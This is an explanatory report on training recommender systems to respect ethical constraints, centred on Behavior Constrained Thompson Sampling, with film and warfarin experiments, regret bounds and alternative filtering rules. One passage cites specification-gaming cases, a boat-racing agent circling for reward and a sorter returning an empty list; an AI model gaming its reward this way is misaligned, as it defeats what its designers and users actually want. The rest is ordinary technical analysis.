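# Training recommender systems to respect ethical constraints from examples and feedback

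## How a recommender learns, and where an ethical constraint enters

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items, such as films, posts or products, for a particular person. Most of these systems learn by showing something, recording how the person responds, and adjusting what they show next. An ethical constraint limits what the system may recommend, regardless of what the person would click on or enjoy. Such a constraint can come from a law, a doctor or a parent.

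The running example is a film service with an account for a nine-year-old whose mother has put some films off limits. IBM researchers used much the same case for a demonstration in 2018. According to VentureBeat, they picked films because plenty of data already existed and because the gap between what a user likes and what a norm permits is easy to see with films. Because the mother sets the limit but the child does the clicking, nobody could work out the limit by studying the clicks.

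### The learning loop

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes the learning loop of a system that chooses which news story to show each visitor to Yahoo's front page. In each round, the algorithm observes the user and the available articles, picks one article, and receives a *reward* of 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise. It then updates how it chooses before the next round. The reward is the number the system is designed to increase, and for a film service it might be a rating or the minutes watched. The system's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, and learning here means changing the policy based on past rewards.

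The system receives a reward signal only for the item it showed. If the service offers the child a cartoon on Saturday and she watches half of it, no record exists of how the pirate film would have done. The service therefore has to choose between exploiting, which means showing whatever looks best on present evidence, and exploring, which means showing something uncertain to find out how it does. Exploring tends to reduce reward today and may make up the loss later. Statisticians call problems like this *bandit* problems, after the one-armed bandit, and picture a gambler who has to learn which of several levers pays best by pulling them.

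A *contextual* bandit adds a description of the situation, which the system reads before it chooses. In the version that Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, build on, the description is a list of d numbers, the context vector c. Each option k has its own list of d weights, μₖ, which the system does not know at the start. The expected reward is the product of the two:

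E[rₖ | c] = μₖ · c

That is, multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. The "linear" in *linear contextual bandit* refers to this assumption.

In an invented example, the context has three entries: a constant 1, a 1 if it is the weekend, and a 1 if the child finished a scary film last week. The cartoon has weights (0.5, 0.1, 0) and a horror film has weights (0.2, 0.1, 0.6). On a Tuesday, for a child with no history of scary films, the expected reward is 0.5 for the cartoon and 0.2 for the horror film. On a Saturday, for a child who finished a scary film last week, it is 0.6 for the cartoon and 0.9 for the horror film. The best choice is now the horror film, and a system that ignored context would miss this change. On a Yahoo dataset of over 33 million events, Li and colleagues measured 12.5% more clicks for their contextual algorithm than for a standard one that ignored context.

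The standard measure of these algorithms is *regret*, the reward lost compared with the best choices the system could have made. Showing the cartoon on that Saturday loses 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 of expected reward, and total regret is the sum of such losses over all rounds. Some regret is unavoidable because the system has to try things, so algorithms are judged by how fast the total grows. Agrawal and Goyal (2012) proved in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* that, for one algorithm, total regret over T rounds grows no faster than d^(3/2) × √T with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors. (In their version, all options share one weight vector and each option has its own context.) Under this bound, four times as many evenings allow only about twice the total regret, so the average regret allowed per evening roughly halves.

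### Thompson sampling

The algorithm in that proof is Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933 and began as a proposal for allocating patients between two treatments in clinical trials. It went largely unnoticed for decades, and companies including Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn now use it, according to Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*. Several of the constrained recommenders in later sections are modifications of it. For the film service it would go like this:

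1. For every film, keep a bell-shaped probability distribution over its weights. The centre is the current best estimate and the width reflects how little the service knows.
2. When the child opens the app, draw one set of weights at random from each film's distribution.
3. Multiply each draw by the context, and show the film with the highest result.
4. Observe the reward and update the distribution of the film shown.

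For step 4, the service stores a matrix B and a running total f for each film. B starts as the identity matrix and f starts at zero. After a film appears in context c and earns reward r, the service adds c·cᵀ to B and r·c to f. The new centre is B⁻¹f, and the new spread (the covariance) is v²B⁻¹, where v is a constant that sets how much the algorithm explores. The arithmetic is simple when the context is just the constant 1. A film with 99 showings and a total reward of 60 has B = 100, so its centre is 0.60 and its standard deviation is v/10. A film with three showings and a total reward of 2 has B = 4, so its centre is 0.50 and its standard deviation is v/2. The rarely shown film has a slightly lower centre, but its draws are spread five times as widely, so occasionally its draw is the highest and the service shows it.

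Russo and colleagues give a simpler example with three options and no context. The system has tried option 1 a thousand times with 600 successes, option 2 a thousand times with 400, and option 3 five times with 2. A greedy algorithm, which always picks the option with the highest estimate, will stay with option 1 more or less forever and never learn whether option 3 is better. A common fix is to pick at random a small share of the time, but these random picks try option 2, which is almost certainly worse than option 1, as often as option 3. Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best one given the evidence so far. Here those probabilities are about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so it continues to test option 3 and almost never tries option 2.

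### Why reward alone does not keep a limit

Suppose the mother has ruled out the horror film. Nothing in the four steps represents her decision. The horror film earns more reward from this child on Saturdays, so the better the algorithm works, the sooner it will settle on that film. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that the constraint does not depend on the reward function, and a forbidden film may well have a high reward. The constraint therefore lowers the reward most for children who have shown the strongest taste for what it forbids.

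Exploration makes things worse. Even if the child would hate the horror film, the algorithm has to show it a few times to learn that, and each showing is a violation, a recommendation that the constraint forbids. Thompson sampling steers towards options whose reward is uncertain, and the reward is nearly always uncertain for a film that the service has hardly ever shown to a nine-year-old.

Regret is also a misleading measure here. A service that always kept the mother's limit would lose 0.3 on every such Saturday, so its total regret would grow linearly for as long as the account existed. In bandit theory, linear regret is a sign that an algorithm has failed to learn. To judge a constrained recommender fairly, one has to measure its regret against the best choice among the films the mother allows.

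All of this can happen without the software malfunctioning. Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, collect cases of specification gaming, where a system raises its score in a way its designers plainly did not want. In one case, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same reward targets and never raced. In another, a sorting program always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. A film service that recommends horror to a child is a more ordinary example of the same problem, because the number it maximises leaves out something that everyone involved cares about.

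### A limit is not one more goal

Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the service shows a forbidden film makes the limit one more goal to trade against the others. On the invented Saturday, the horror film still ranks first with any penalty below 0.3. A designer can raise the penalty to 0.5, but a forbidden film whose reward is 0.6 higher than that of the best allowed film would still rank first. With rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty larger than 1 would keep forbidden films from winning any single choice, but the designer would then be prohibiting them rather than weighing the limit against other goals.

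A strict constraint instead removes options before the system compares them. Russo and colleagues show that this changes Thompson sampling very little, at least when the permitted set is known. In their example, a commuter is learning the fastest route to work, and some roads are closed on some days. The algorithm draws its sample as before, then picks the best route among those still open. The permitted set can change from day to day, as long as it does not depend on the unknown weights except through what the system has already observed. The mother's list meets that condition because whether she forbids a film does not depend on how much her daughter would enjoy it. So if the service had a complete and correct list of forbidden films, there would be almost no problem left to solve.

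Not everyone wants constraints to be that strict. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, separate hard constraints, which a system must never violate, from soft ones, which it may relax to pursue other goals. They compare this to the distinction ethicists draw between absolute duties and duties that hold unless something weightier overrides them. A mother might well want both kinds, forbidding all graphic violence but allowing some bad language. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' algorithm, Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling, whoever sets up the system chooses how strict the constraints are by setting a weight.

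Rossi and Mattei call the general goal "ethically bounded" AI. They argue that a system needs some freedom in how it reaches a goal if it has to cope with unexpected situations, and that ethical principles should limit that freedom. Subjective preferences guide the choice within those limits, but the principles take priority. They compare this to a person choosing a dinner that suits both their tastes and a diet set by their doctor. They also want the principles and preferences to be separable, so that a designer could write the principles as rules and learn the preferences from data, or the reverse. In 2018 they said they did not know how to combine two such different components, and they did not claim to know who should set the limits.

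### Rules, examples and sentences

The mother can tell the service what she wants in several ways. She can state an explicit rule, such as "nothing in the horror category". She can give examples by marking some films as fine and others as forbidden when she sets up the account. Or she can write a sentence in ordinary language, such as "nothing that will give her nightmares".

A rule is the easiest form for a machine to follow and for a person to check, but it works only if the films already have the labels it needs. If she is worried about animals dying and the catalogue has no label for that, she can't write the rule. Examples don't need such labels, but the software has to work out what they have in common. A sentence is the easiest form for her to provide but leaves the most to interpretation, so it became practical only once software could handle language well. Speaking to VentureBeat,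 Mattei mentioned wishes such as seeing more variety or spending less time on one's phone, and noted that people who can set a limit on themselves can also override it. The nine-year-old's account avoids this problem because someone else set the limit.

Machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral decision-making into machines, has older terms for the same choice. Most researchers cite the scheme in *Artificial morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005). In a *top-down* approach, people write the principles into the system; in a *bottom-up* approach, the system learns them from cases; hybrids combine the two. *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues (2020), describes the trade-offs. Top-down systems behave predictably, but some human knowledge may be lost when it is translated into code, and each exception requires an amendment, until the rule is extremely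 long. The mother's ban on violence, for example, would soon need exceptions for slapstick, history documentaries and perhaps the film about the fox. Bottom-up systems avoid this but need consistently labelled data, and they may learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike those they learned from.

Purely learned systems are also harder to check. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) points out that engineers can verify written principles with long-established methods for proving properties of programs, whereas for a purely learned system they get only probabilistic assurances that rest on strong assumptions. In the middle case, where a system learns explicit rules from data, the older methods can be applied to those rules. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) sorts approaches for language models into the same three groups. Its example of the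 bottom-up, or learned, approach is Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million human annotations.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) warn that bottom-up learning is limited because the word "values" covers both what people happen to prefer and ethical principles that one can reasonably defend, and we come to know the two in different ways. The mother's examples are evidence of what she wants for her daughter, but not that she is right. This is probably fine for a family film account, since most people would grant her the authority to decide. It is much harder to accept when a company supplies the examples and the limits apply to strangers.

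Rossi and Mattei classify the film recommender as bottom-up. That seems right for the content of the limit, which the system learns from examples, but the designers wrote in the rule that the limit outranks the child's taste. In that respect the system is a hybrid, as most usable ones probably are.

Mattei's reason for using examples despite these drawbacks was scale. An explicit set of rules is easy to define, he told VentureBeat, but with vast amounts of data "you can't always write down exactly all the rules". Balakrishnan and colleagues add a more practical reason. Often the only information available is a record of good and bad decisions by a doctor or a parent. This teacher, their term for whoever supplies the examples, will not be around to comment on every later recommendation. The researchers note that existing bandit methods can handle several versions of the problem when the constraints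 are known in advance, but they found no work in the literature on the case where the system has only examples.

Mattei's argument is stronger for video that anyone can upload, where nobody has labelled anything, than it is for films. Films number only in the thousands, and most come with an age rating and a genre, so a rule like "nothing above the lowest rating" would spare the mother much of the work.

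Examples can also leave the mother's rule ambiguous, however many films she marks. Suppose she allows two cartoons and forbids two war films. She may object to violence, in which case a violent cartoon is also forbidden, or she may want her daughter to watch only animation, in which case it is allowed. Both rules fit all four examples. A violent cartoon on her forbidden list would settle which one she means, but she would have to think of adding it, or the service would need a way to identify it as the film to ask her about.

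## Learning a constraint from allowed and forbidden examples

Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling (BCTS) is an algorithm for a service that can learn the mother's limit only from her verdicts on particular films. *Using Contextual Bandits with Behavioral Constraints for Constrained Online Movie Recommendation* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated it with an interactive film recommender, which could also highlight the features that made a film look rewarding or acceptable. According to VentureBeat's *IBM researchers train AI to follow code of ethics*, a slider in the demonstration let parents balance their principles against the child's preferences. The same four researchers presented the theorems and experiments at the AAAI conference in 2019.

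### The algorithm

BCTS keeps two estimates for every option. One predicts the reward, as in ordinary Thompson sampling, and the other predicts whether the teacher would allow the option. During the teaching phase, the mother answers questions and nobody watches anything. Each of its N rounds has four steps:

1. The system receives a context c.
2. It picks one option to ask about, either by Thompson sampling on the verdicts so far or at random.
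3. The teacher gives a verdict on that option alone: 1 if she allows it, 0 if she forbids it.
4. The system updates its permissibility estimate for that option. The arithmetic is the same as for rewards, with the verdict in place of the reward.

The mother then hands over the tablet, and the recommendation phase begins. In each of its T rounds:

1. The system receives a context c.
2. For every option k, it draws one set of reward weights, mₖ, and one set of permissibility weights, eₖ, at random from the two bell-shaped distributions it has learned.
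3. It computes a score for every option and shows the option with the highest:

   score(k) = σ × (mₖ · c) + (1 − σ) × (eₖ · c)

4. It observes the reward and updates the reward estimate for that option. No verdict arrives, so the permissibility estimates stay as they were.

The weight σ (sigma) runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the system uses only what it learned from the teacher, and at 1 it uses only the reward. In the invented Saturday example, the cartoon has an expected reward of 0.6 and the horror film 0.9. Suppose the system has learned a permissibility of 0.95 for the cartoon and 0.05 for the horror film. With σ = 0.25, the cartoon scores 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86 and the horror film scores 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.05 ≈ 0.26, so the cartoon ranks first. A higher σ could reverse the order.

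Balakrishnan and colleagues use the verdict inconsistently. Their scoring formula adds it, so a high number must mean "allowed", but elsewhere they describe the system as minimising the same number and sum it to count errors, which implies the opposite. In this report, 1 always means "allowed".

After the permissibility estimates are frozen, the system still draws from them at random in the recommendation phase, but it learns nothing about permissibility from the results. An option with only a few verdicts therefore keeps its wide spread for the life of the account, and a random draw can make it look allowed at any time. Using the centre of the distribution would probably be safer at this stage, since drawing at random only makes sense when the system can learn from the outcome. Balakrishnan and colleagues do not report trying this.

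The algorithm can also learn only limits that it can express through the features in the context. If those features are genres and a mother rejects films because animals die in them, the system can only link her rejections to genres such as "drama" or "adventure", however many examples she gives. Someone has to supply features that track what she cares about.

### What the theorems bound

Balakrishnan and colleagues prove two upper bounds on regret. Write A(T) for the bound on ordinary contextual Thompson sampling over T rounds, which grows more slowly than T. Their first theorem compares BCTS with a system that always picks the option with the highest expected reward, allowed or not. With high probability,

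regret ≤ σ × A(T) + (1 − σ) × C × T

where C is a constant that depends on the sizes of the contexts and weights. The second term grows in proportion to time. As with the invented Saturdays, some growth of this kind is the price of keeping the mother's limit.

Balakrishnan and colleagues add that the ordinary bound returns if the constrained policy is close to the reward-maximising one. An intermediate step of the proof in their preprint supports this, because the second term at that point contains the difference between the two sets of weights. The last step replaces the difference with a sum, which does not shrink when the two policies agree, so the printed theorem is weaker than their claim. The proof also subtracts the chosen option's blended score from the best expected reward, which treats permissibility as if it were reward.

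The second theorem changes what counts as the best choice. The optimum is now the option with the highest blended score, computed from the true weights and an ideal setting σ*. Against this optimum,

regret ≤ max(σ*, σ) × A(T) + max(1 − σ*, 1 − σ) × A(N)

Both terms now grow more slowly than the number of rounds they cover. Much of this comes from redefining the optimum, since withholding the horror film no longer counts as a loss if the ideal blend would withhold it too. The ideal blend is still a different standard from the best film the mother allows, and the two coincide only if σ* is low enough that the blend never picks a forbidden film.

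The second term adds up the constraint errors over the N teaching rounds, when a wrong guess harms nobody, and leaves out the T rounds in which the child is watching. It also grows with N, so the guarantee gets looser as the mother teaches more. The proof assumes that the system chose its teaching questions by Thompson sampling, so it doesn't cover random questions.

Neither theorem bounds the number of violations. A mistake in the learned constraint can recur every evening because the system never receives a verdict that would correct it. If the frozen estimates lead to a forbidden film on one evening in a hundred, the system commits about 500 violations in 50,000 recommendations and 1,000 in 100,000. All the evidence that BCTS keeps violations low comes from experiments.

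### The film experiment

Balakrishnan and colleagues started from MovieLens 20M, a public dataset of 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users. They kept the 100 users who had rated the most films and the 1,000 films with the most ratings. Many ratings were still missing, so the researchers predicted them from the ratings of similar users. Each film's context was a list of ten numbers recording its genres.

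The dataset contains no ages or parental limits, so the researchers invented both. They assigned each user a random age band, from 12–17 up to 65 and over, in the proportions of the US census. They then drew up a table of 7 age bands by 10 genres, marking each genre as allowed or forbidden for each band. A film was forbidden to a user if any of its genres was forbidden for that user's age band. The system was given only verdicts derived from the table, not the table itself.

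The options were the users and the contexts were the films, which is unusual for a film recommender. In each round the system received a film and picked which of the 100 users to recommend it to. BCTS keeps separate weights for each option, so with users as options, the system learns how each user's limits depend on genre and can apply that to films the teacher never judged. If the options were films, the system would learn nothing about one horror film from the mother's verdict on another. A service could use the same weights to rank all films for one child, but the experiment did not test this.

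The researchers set aside 200 films for teaching and did not use them in the recommendation phase. They repeated the experiment five times, with a different 200 films each time, and averaged the results over 50,000 recommendations per run. For comparison, they ran an agent that had the rule table and chose only among allowed matches. Each cell in the table below gives the average regret per recommendation, then the number of violations.

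| Teaching questions | N | Rules given | σ = 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | 5,000 | 0.214 / 0 | 0.310 / 787 | 0.279 / 572 | 0.240 / 878 | 0.204 / 4,834 | 0.176 / 22,007 |
| Thompson | 50,000 | 0.220 / 0 | 0.288 / 322 | 0.242 / 349 | 0.224 / 525 | 0.212 / 2,198 | 0.182 / 23,390 |
| Thompson | 100,000 | 0.207 / 0 | 0.284 / 489 | 0.220 / 542 | 0.206 / 734 | 0.201 / 2,413 | 0.171 / 22,900 |
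| Random | 5,000 | 0.215 / 0 | 0.293 / 177 | 0.275 / 258 | 0.241 / 646 | 0.201 / 3,045 | 0.179 / 24,155 |
| Random | 50,000 | 0.222 / 0 | 0.289 / 1.0 | 0.245 / 6.6 | 0.205 / 200 | 0.183 / 2,582 | 0.182 / 27,541 |
| Random | 100,000 | 0.229 / 0 | 0.277 / 0.0 | 0.222 / 4.6 | 0.193 / 212 | 0.181 / 2,417 | 0.181 / 27,654 |

A system that ignored the constraint (σ = 1) broke it in roughly half of its recommendations. After 100,000 random questions, a system with σ = 0.25 broke it an average of 4.6 times in 50,000 recommendations.

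The paper's most striking claim is about this run. Balakrishnan and colleagues write that it made no errors and got more reward than the agent that knew the rules. They are wrong about the errors, since in their table the run with no violations is the one at σ = 0, which had a higher regret of 0.277. This run did have lower average regret than the agent with the rules, 0.222 against 0.229, but the difference probably means little. That agent doesn't use the teaching examples, so its regret should be the same in every row, yet it ranges from 0.207 to 0.229, a much wider spread than the 0.007 difference. It is fairer to say that BCTS did about as well as an agent with the rules and almost never broke them, which is still a good result.

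The result at σ = 0.5 is harder to explain. After 100,000 random questions, the agent with σ = 0.5 had an average regret 0.036 below that of the agent with the rules, or about 1,800 units of reward over the whole run. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as the researchers define them, the 212 violations by the σ = 0.5 agent can account for at most 212 of those units. Most of the advantage must come from something other than breaking the rules, and the researchers do not say what.

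The 100,000 questions cover 100 users, so teaching on this scale is less unrealistic for a parent than it sounds. With random questions, N = 5,000 comes to about 50 verdicts per user, which a patient parent could manage. At σ = 0.25, that many questions left 258 violations in 50,000 recommendations, or about 0.5%. There are only 20,000 possible questions for 200 films and 100 users, so a teacher who answers 100,000 has answered each one about five times.

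Other parts of the set-up also made the task easier than the mother's. The verdicts contained no mistakes and depended only on genres, which the system could see. The researchers assigned ages at random, so a user's limits were unrelated to their tastes. A "twelve-year-old" had the ratings of whichever heavy film-watcher was assigned that age. Some of these simulated children may, by chance, have badly wanted what they were forbidden, but the experiment doesn't test that case systematically.

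### Warfarin: a constraint that always costs reward

The second experiment does build in a conflict. It uses a dataset on warfarin, a common blood thinner whose correct dose varies a good deal between patients. Each context has 39 entries, including the patient's age, sex and other medicines. The system chooses a low, medium or high dose and is rewarded for choosing the correct one.

Balakrishnan and colleagues added a fourth option, no dose, and gave patients two invented features at random. They supposed that warfarin would seriously harm the quality of life of anyone with both features, so the constraint forbade prescribing it to those patients. Only a correct dose earns a reward, so obeying the constraint always means giving up a possible reward. The table gives average regret and violations over 20,000 patients.

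| Teaching questions | N | Rules given | σ = 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | 5,000 | 0.525 / 0 | 0.737 / 178 | 0.558 / 1,488 | 0.386 / 4,828 | 0.369 / 5,106 |
| Thompson | 100,000 | 0.525 / 0 | 0.737 / 86 | 0.383 / 4,714 | 0.367 / 4,943 | 0.365 / 5,091 |
| Random | 5,000 | 0.526 / 0 | 0.765 / 91 | 0.553 / 211 | 0.387 / 4,344 | 0.364 / 5,134 |
| Random | 100,000 | 0.526 / 0 | 0.755 / 143 | 0.525 / 170 | 0.392 / 4,151 | 0.367 / 5,114 |

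At σ = 1 the system gave warfarin to about 5,100 patients who should not have had it. That is about a quarter of the total, as expected if each invented feature occurred in half the patients. The regret figures are consistent with this. The unconstrained system gets the dose right about 63% of the time, and losing a quarter of those correct doses would raise regret by about 0.16 per patient, almost exactly the gap between 0.367 and 0.526.

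With random teaching and σ = 0.25, the system matched the regret of the agent with the rules and made about 170 violations. At σ = 0.5, it broke the constraint nearly as often as it would have without teaching, whereas the same setting in the film experiment led to only 212 violations in 50,000. The safe range for σ therefore depends on how strongly the reward conflicts with the constraint, which the people setting up the system are unlikely to know beforehand.

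The text and the tables also differ here. In the text, a system with σ = 0.25 and 50,000 examples makes 1,500 mistakes and all the others make nearly 20,000. The tables give that system 2,705 mistakes after Thompson teaching and 183 after random teaching, and no setting is much above 5,100.

### Which questions teach best

Balakrishnan and colleagues found it surprising that random questions taught the film constraint better than Thompson sampling did. With σ = 0, violations after random teaching fell steadily from 177 to 0 as N rose from 5,000 to 100,000. After Thompson teaching, they went from 787 to 296, 322, 224 and then up to 489. The σ = 1 results, which don't use teaching, also differ between the two sets of runs, so the sets are not perfectly matched. But that difference is far too small to explain the gap between 489 violations and none.

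The researchers offer no explanation. A likely one is that Thompson sampling treats "allowed" verdicts as rewards to collect, whereas the teaching phase only needs to produce good estimates by the time it ends. Once Thompson sampling finds options that the teacher accepts, it mostly keeps asking about those, but good estimates also require plenty of verdicts on forbidden options. The system has no need to avoid forbidden options during teaching, because the mother can say no to any number of horror films without her daughter seeing one.

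Bandit theory supports this in general terms. *Simple regret* is the loss from the final recommendation, ignoring losses during the experimentation before it. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that the smaller the guaranteed regret during experimentation, the larger the lower bound on simple regret, whatever rule makes the final choice. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) concludes that minimizing the two kinds of regret calls for different algorithms. These results make the explanation plausible but don't prove it, because they are about finding a single best option, whereas BCTS has to learn which of many options are permitted.

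In the warfarin experiment with σ = 0, Thompson teaching was slightly better than random teaching at N = 100,000 (86 violations against 143), but with σ = 0.25 it was far worse (4,714 against 170). It also got worse with more teaching. One possible reason is that "no dose" is always allowed, so Thompson sampling soon finds an acceptable choice for the restricted patients and stops requesting feedback on giving them a dose. The system then correctly estimates that no dose is more acceptable than a dose, but underestimates by how much. Suppose it estimates the permissibility of a forbidden dose at 0.8 and of no dose at 1. At σ = 0 it still correctly chooses no dose. At σ = 0.25, a dose with an expected reward of 0.7 scores 0.775 and no dose scores 0.75, so the patient gets the drug. Testing this explanation would require data on which choices the system requested feedback on, which Balakrishnan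 and colleagues don't report.

Random questions are still wasteful. Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022), in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, study how to choose better ones when the system knows the reward of every option but not the constraint. Their algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning, works by elimination:

1. From the answers so far, compute a range within which each option's constraint value almost certainly lies.
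2. Set aside every option whose whole range is on the allowed side of the limit or whose whole range is on the forbidden side.
3. Discard every option with a lower reward than the best one that is certainly allowed.
4. Ask questions that narrow the ranges of the remaining options, and repeat until none remain.

Step 3 saves the most effort. Suppose the service knows that the child would enjoy a violent cartoon most, then a gentle cartoon, then a war film, and that her mother allows the gentle cartoon. The service no longer needs to ask about the war film, because the child would prefer the gentle cartoon anyway. The only useful question left is whether the mother allows the violent cartoon. Her answer would also show whether she objects to violence or to anything that isn't animated.

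Lindner and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the best allowed option with high probability. In the worst case, the number of questions grows in proportion to d/C², up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and C is the distance from the limit to the option nearest to it. Borderline films can therefore require many more questions, since halving that distance can quadruple the number. In their synthetic tests, the algorithm needed fewer questions than choosing them uniformly at random, and on a simple test problem a variant of it beat methods that favoured high-reward options. Most of the methods they compared it with also found the right answer eventually, so its advantage was that it needed fewer questions.

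In a driving simulation with yes-or-no feedback, the guaranteed version needed around 100,000 questions. Replacing the proven ranges with narrower ones chosen by hand cut this to around 1,000. The narrower ranges come with no guarantee, but the system found the right controller every time once they were wide enough. The film service would be a harder case, because it doesn't know the child's tastes at the start and has to choose again every evening. A film that step 3 discarded might matter later if her tastes changed.

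All of this assumes that asking is harmless. In a drug trial, the only way to find out whether a dose is safe may be to give it to somebody. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) therefore requires the system to stay within initially unknown safety limits even while it learns. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) also covers finding the best safe option. Its method chooses queries to balance the effort of showing that an option is unsafe against the effort of showing that it is merely worse.

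### Later work

Few researchers seem to have taken up the exact problem that BCTS addresses, in which a teacher gives verdicts only at the start. The original team published a journal version, *Using multi-armed bandits to learn ethical priorities for online AI systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2019). Rossi told VentureBeat that the team had also experimented with examples that expressed priorities instead of a yes or no. As a next step, they proposed letting the system ask the teacher questions during the recommendation phase.

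Research on constrained bandits has grown, and *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020) cites the film demonstration. But recent work mostly assumes that the system keeps receiving information about the constraint. For instance, in a test problem in *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025), the system observes a reward and a cost after every choice. The cost measures how much of the limit the choice uses up, or how far it exceeds it. In the film service, the mother would have to give a verdict after every recommendation.

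With that extra information, researchers can prove a guarantee that Balakrishnan and colleagues could not. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) bounds the total violation over all rounds, counting only the amounts by which the expected cost exceeds the limit, so a very mild film on Monday cannot make up for a horror film on Saturday. The guarantee requires every context to have some choice that is safe by a clear margin, which a film catalogue would normally satisfy. *Safety by Design* (2026) keeps the actual cost below a known threshold with high probability, whereas many earlier methods limited only the expected cost.

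Robotics researchers have stayed closer to learning from examples. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a person watches a robot and ends the run when it becomes unsafe, a signal about as simple as the mother's yes or no. Conformal prediction then uses the labelled cases to set a warning system's threshold so that it flags a chosen fraction of the robot's future errors. BCTS has no comparable guarantee. A film service could try something similar by setting aside some of the mother's verdicts and using them to decide how sure it must be before it shows a film. The guarantee would weaken if later films differed much from the ones she had judged.

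Other recent work deals with a shortage of forbidden examples, which is likely if the mother mostly marks films her daughter already enjoys. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) infers constraints without examples of violations by assuming that an expert's movements are close to the best possible within the limits. If the expert takes a detour, something on the direct route is presumably off limits. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) also does without unsafe examples, and its tests include teaching a simulated quadcopter to avoid collisions. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) makes up for the missing violations with a plain-language description of the constraint. The detour argument would not help much with a list of approved films, because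 a film missing from the list may be one the mother has forbidden or one she has never heard of.

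## Combining the constraint with the user's preferences

After a service estimates how much the child would enjoy each film and how acceptable her mother would find it, it still needs a rule for choosing when the two estimates conflict. The first estimate is the film's appeal, a (its expected reward), and the second is its permissibility, p, both between 0 and 1. The rule can trade a off against p, discard films with a low p, cap violations on average, or compare two whole rankings. Services with identical estimates can treat the same horror film quite differently depending on this rule.

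### A weight is a price

BCTS uses a weighted sum, σ × a + (1 − σ) × p. Suppose a forbidden horror film has an appeal of 0.9 and a permissibility of 0.1, and a comedy has 0.5 and 0.9. Their scores are

horror = 0.9σ + 0.1(1 − σ) = 0.1 + 0.8σ

comedy = 0.5σ + 0.9(1 − σ) = 0.9 − 0.4σ

The two are equal when 1.2σ = 0.8, so the horror film wins once σ exceeds 2/3.

For any such pair, let Δa be the forbidden film's lead in appeal and Δp the allowed film's lead in permissibility. The forbidden film wins when

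σ × Δa > (1 − σ) × Δp, or equivalently Δa > ((1 − σ)/σ) × Δp

The fraction (1 − σ)/σ is the amount of extra appeal that makes up for one unit of lost permissibility: 3 units at σ = 0.25, 1 at σ = 0.5, and 0.5 at σ = 2/3. In the example, at σ = 2/3, it takes 0.4 units of extra appeal to make up for the permissibility gap of 0.8, which is exactly the horror film's lead in appeal. Under a prohibition, no amount of extra appeal would be enough.

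A large enough weight on the constraint works like a ban, just as a large enough penalty does. If the service knew every verdict perfectly, Δp would be 1 and no forbidden film could win at any σ below 0.5. Learned estimates can leave a smaller gap between allowed and forbidden options. If the smallest gap is g, guaranteeing that no forbidden option wins requires σ < g/(1 + g), which for a gap of 0.2 means σ below about 0.17. In the invented warfarin case, the gap was 0.2 and the forbidden dose led by 0.7 in appeal, so the break-even point was 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 and σ = 0.25 was too high. Whoever sets σ would need to know g, which depends on the mistakes the system will make.

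Setting σ very low also has a drawback, because σ affects the ranking of films that the mother allows. For example, suppose one allowed film has an appeal of 0.7 and an estimated permissibility of 0.85, and another has 0.4 and 1. At σ = 0.25 they score about 0.81 and 0.85, so the service shows the less appealing film because its estimated permissibility is slightly higher.

The strength of the penalty also depends on the units of reward. If the service switches from a rating between 0 and 1 to minutes watched and leaves σ at 0.25, a permissibility gap of 0.8 equals a penalty of only 2.4 minutes. The system would then recommend a horror film over the comedy if the child would watch it for three minutes longer.

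### Filtering out what the teacher forbids

A filter, which machine-learning researchers often call a mask, doesn't let appeal compensate for anything:

show the film with the highest a among those with p ≥ τ

With the threshold τ (tau) at 0.5, the comedy ranks above the horror film, and would even if the horror film's appeal were 1. The films that pass the threshold are ranked only by the child's taste, so the duller film no longer wins.

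The filter can't correct mistakes in p, though. If the service wrongly rates a forbidden film above τ, it ranks the film by appeal alone. The child never sees an allowed film that is wrongly rated below τ, so the service can't learn from her clicks whether she would have liked it.

Suppose the mother would forbid 300 films in a catalogue of 1,000, and the filter misses 2% of the forbidden films and blocks 5% of the allowed ones. Six forbidden films get through and 35 allowed ones are blocked. Forbidden films make up only 0.9% of the 671 that remain, but the violation rate can be far higher because the service picks the most appealing film left rather than a random one. For a child who loves horror, that could easily be one of the six.

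Raising τ reduces violations and increases needless exclusions. If p is a reliable probability that the mother would allow the film, and a violation is L times as bad as a needless exclusion, the service should show the film only when p > L × (1 − p). That gives

τ = L/(1 + L)
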